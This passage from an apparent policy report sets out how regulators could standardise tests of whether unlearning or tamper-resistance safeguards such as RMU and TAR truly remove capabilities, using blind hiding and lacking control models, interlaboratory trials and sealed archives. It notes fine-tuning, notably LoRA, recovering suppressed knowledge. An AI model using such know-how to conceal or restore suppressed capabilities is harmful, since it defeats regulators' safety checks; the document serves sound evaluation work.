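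One hiding control is too few, because a laboratory might catch an easily recovered capability and miss a well-hidden one. RMU can be the easy case. The retrained TAR version is harder because only some runs restore the knowledge, so a laboratory that skips the repeats may miss it. Laboratories can use the first TAR version to check their scoring, because one that finds only 24% before fine-tuning is using a prompt or scoring rule that misses knowledge the model can already show.

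A regulator can't be sure that a model trained on filtered data lacks knowledge of a real subject, because filters miss documents. If it uses invented facts instead, it can control exactly which models are trained on them. It could train pairs of billion-parameter models, at about $400 each, and include the facts in the pretraining data of only one model in each pair. Adding the facts later by fine-tuning would be cheaper, but facts added that way may be unusually easy to remove.

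The results on the two controls help locate a fault.

| Hiding control | Lacking control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The laboratory can tell the two apart |
| Passes | Passes | The training is too weak, or the scoring misses knowledge |
| Fails | Fails | The training teaches the answers, or the laboratory handled the reference model differently |
| Passes | Fails | The laboratory may have mixed up the models |

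To qualify, a laboratory should test a series of control models without knowing which is which. Some of these models have to be unpublished, because staff could recognise a public one by its fingerprint.

The requirements must allow for chance. With 1,000 paired questions, a 5-point margin and no variation between runs, a lacking control passes 89% of the time, so even a perfect laboratory would pass all five lacking controls only 56% of the time. With 2,000 questions, each lacking control passes about 99% of the time. A reasonable rule would use 2,000 questions and require the laboratory to fail every hiding control, fail no lacking control and return "not determined" at most once.

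Correct verdicts alone are weak evidence of skill. After 20 correct verdicts out of 20, the regulator can say with 95% confidence only that the laboratory's error rate is below 14%, so it should also compare the laboratory's measured excess recovery with the value other laboratories found. Qualification should cover only model sizes and training methods similar to those tested, and the laboratory should renew it every year and after any major software change.

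### What joint government tests have found

Governments have some experience of running tests together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a first trial led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

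The third exercise, which the network announced in July 2025, is the most useful model for a recovery test. It tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

In the cybersecurity part, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks. They shared a baseline of 10 attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the same tools and temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Each then changed different settings, one at a time.

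The choice of benchmark affected success most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. Higher temperatures lowered one model's success but not the other's, possibly because the second model also had limits on which tokens it could choose, so a standard has to fix all the sampling settings together.

Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. One model reached the token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in the harder benchmark, yet doubling the limit barely helped. A tester who saw only how often the model ran out of tokens might have wrongly blamed the limit for these failures.

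In the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the tests and institutes from several countries judged the results. Two language models also judged them. One model's verdicts differed from the human verdicts in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. The models' verdicts were usually more lenient.

People also disagreed about whether a request was malicious, and some marked unclear cases as impossible to judge while others gave a verdict anyway. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on ambiguous tasks before testing. A recovery test with four-choice questions would mostly avoid this problem, but one that scores written plans would not.

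The exercise has limits as a model. It involved no fine-tuning, and the fraud and leakage results came from a single run of 156 tasks per language and model. The institutes divided the cybersecurity variations among themselves, so those results are better evidence of which settings matter than of how much laboratories differ when they follow the same instructions.

### A trial between laboratories

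ISO 5725, a family of international standards on measurement accuracy, describes how to measure that difference. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021) reproduces its second part. Several laboratories measure the same set of samples, each the same number of times. In each laboratory, the same operator repeats the measurement on the same equipment within a short time. If earlier results might influence later ones, the organisers can code the samples so that the operator doesn't know which are repeats.

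The standard treats each result *y* as a sum:

y = m + B + e.

Here *m* is the average over all laboratories, *B* is the amount by which one laboratory tends to differ from that average, and *e* is the random error of a single measurement. The reproducibility variance is then

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²,

where s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories and s_r the standard deviation of repeats within one.

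The method applies only to results on a continuous scale, so a recovery trial should analyse excess recovery rather than the pass-or-fail verdict. Each repeat should be a complete test with a new hyperparameter search, because repeating only the final run would hide differences caused by the search.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 points between repeats within a laboratory and 2 points between laboratories. The reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, is then √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5 points. If a model's excess recovery averages 1 point and a pass requires a measured excess below 2.2 points, about 68% of laboratories would pass it. Two laboratories chosen at random would disagree about 43% of the time.

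More repeats would hardly help, because two laboratories would still disagree about 40% of the time even if each ran enough to eliminate its own random error. The regulator would have to find out why the laboratories differ and tighten the procedure. Until then, the pass rule should include the variation between laboratories, s_L. With 1,000 paired questions and a 5-point margin, this would lower the largest gap that passes from 2.2 points to about 0.6.

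Running the trial in three stages would help find the cause:

1. Every laboratory scores the same models, which the organiser has already fine-tuned. Any difference must come from scoring.
2. Every laboratory carries out the same few training runs with prescribed settings and seeds. New differences point to software or hardware.
3. Every laboratory carries out the full test twice on coded models. These include a hiding control, a lacking control and two models that learned only part of the subject.

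With eight laboratories and one reference model, the third stage would involve 80 searches. At 85 runs per search, it would cost about $22,000 if each run uses 1 exaFLOP and $220,000 if each uses 10. Even with eight laboratories, the estimate of s_R in the example above could be off by more than 40%. Only three institutes ran the network's cybersecurity tests, so early estimates will be rough.

ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, permits preliminary trials of methods that are not yet standard, such as today's recovery tests. These trials are for evaluating the method. Part 1 leaves the assessment of a laboratory's competence to ISO 13528. The organisers should examine outlying results before removing any, because the one laboratory that recovers a capability may be the only one that tested properly.

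### The test report

A second laboratory should be able to repeat the test from the report and the sealed materials alone. The report should contain:

- the claim under test, the version of the protocol, the verdict, and the scores with their uncertainty;
- fingerprints of the tested model, the reference model, the controls, the data and the software package;
- the type and number of processors, the numerical precision, and the computation and staff time used;
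- every trial, including failed ones, with its settings, seed, actual data order and score at each checkpoint;
- the prompt formats, sampling settings and scoring rule, and how often human checkers disagreed with any automated judge;
- the laboratory's results on the control models at the time of the test, and in its latest trial with other laboratories;
- every departure from the protocol, with the reason and the name of whoever approved it.

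The summary should give the highest recovery as well as the average. TAR's original main table averaged over 28 fine-tuning runs. Only two used LoRA, which largely defeated the safeguard, so the two most informative results had a combined weight of 7% in the average. The public version of the report should list what it omits.

### Revising the protocol

A regulator will have to revise the protocol as models and training methods change, and each revision could make old results hard to compare with new ones. The network had this problem in its third exercise, where the best pass rates on agent tasks were around 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% on conversations in the previous exercise. The drop suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but it doesn't show how much harder, because the models, risks, languages and amount of data had also changed.

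Some revisions to a standard are harmless. The latest edition of the ISO standard for laboratory trials, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), mainly corrects typing errors, subscripts and references. The 2019 edition allowed alternative tests for outliers, provided that they performed similarly. A recovery standard could follow both precedents by requiring no new evidence for corrections of wording, but requiring a comparison with the old version before any change of software or scoring.

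To compare a new protocol with the old one, the regulator keeps a sealed archive of control models and previously tested models. Several laboratories run both protocols on all of them. If the results agree within a limit set in advance, the regulator issues the new protocol as a minor version, and results from both versions remain comparable. Otherwise, it issues the new protocol as a major version and publishes both sets of results.

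A single conversion factor would not be enough to compare scores from before and after a major change to the protocol. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, adding the start token to a plain question raised the undefended model's score by 2 points and the first TAR version's by 16, but lowered the retrained version's by 4. No correction based on the undefended model could have predicted the other two changes. To compare an old model with a new one, a laboratory has to retest the old model under the new protocol, which is possible only if the regulator has kept the old model's weights and its reference model.

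Every verdict should include the protocol version the laboratory used, and it should stay unchanged when the protocol is updated. If the archive shows that the old protocol missed a suppressed capability, the regulator should retest the models whose verdicts are most likely to be wrong for the same reason and record the new result beside the old one.
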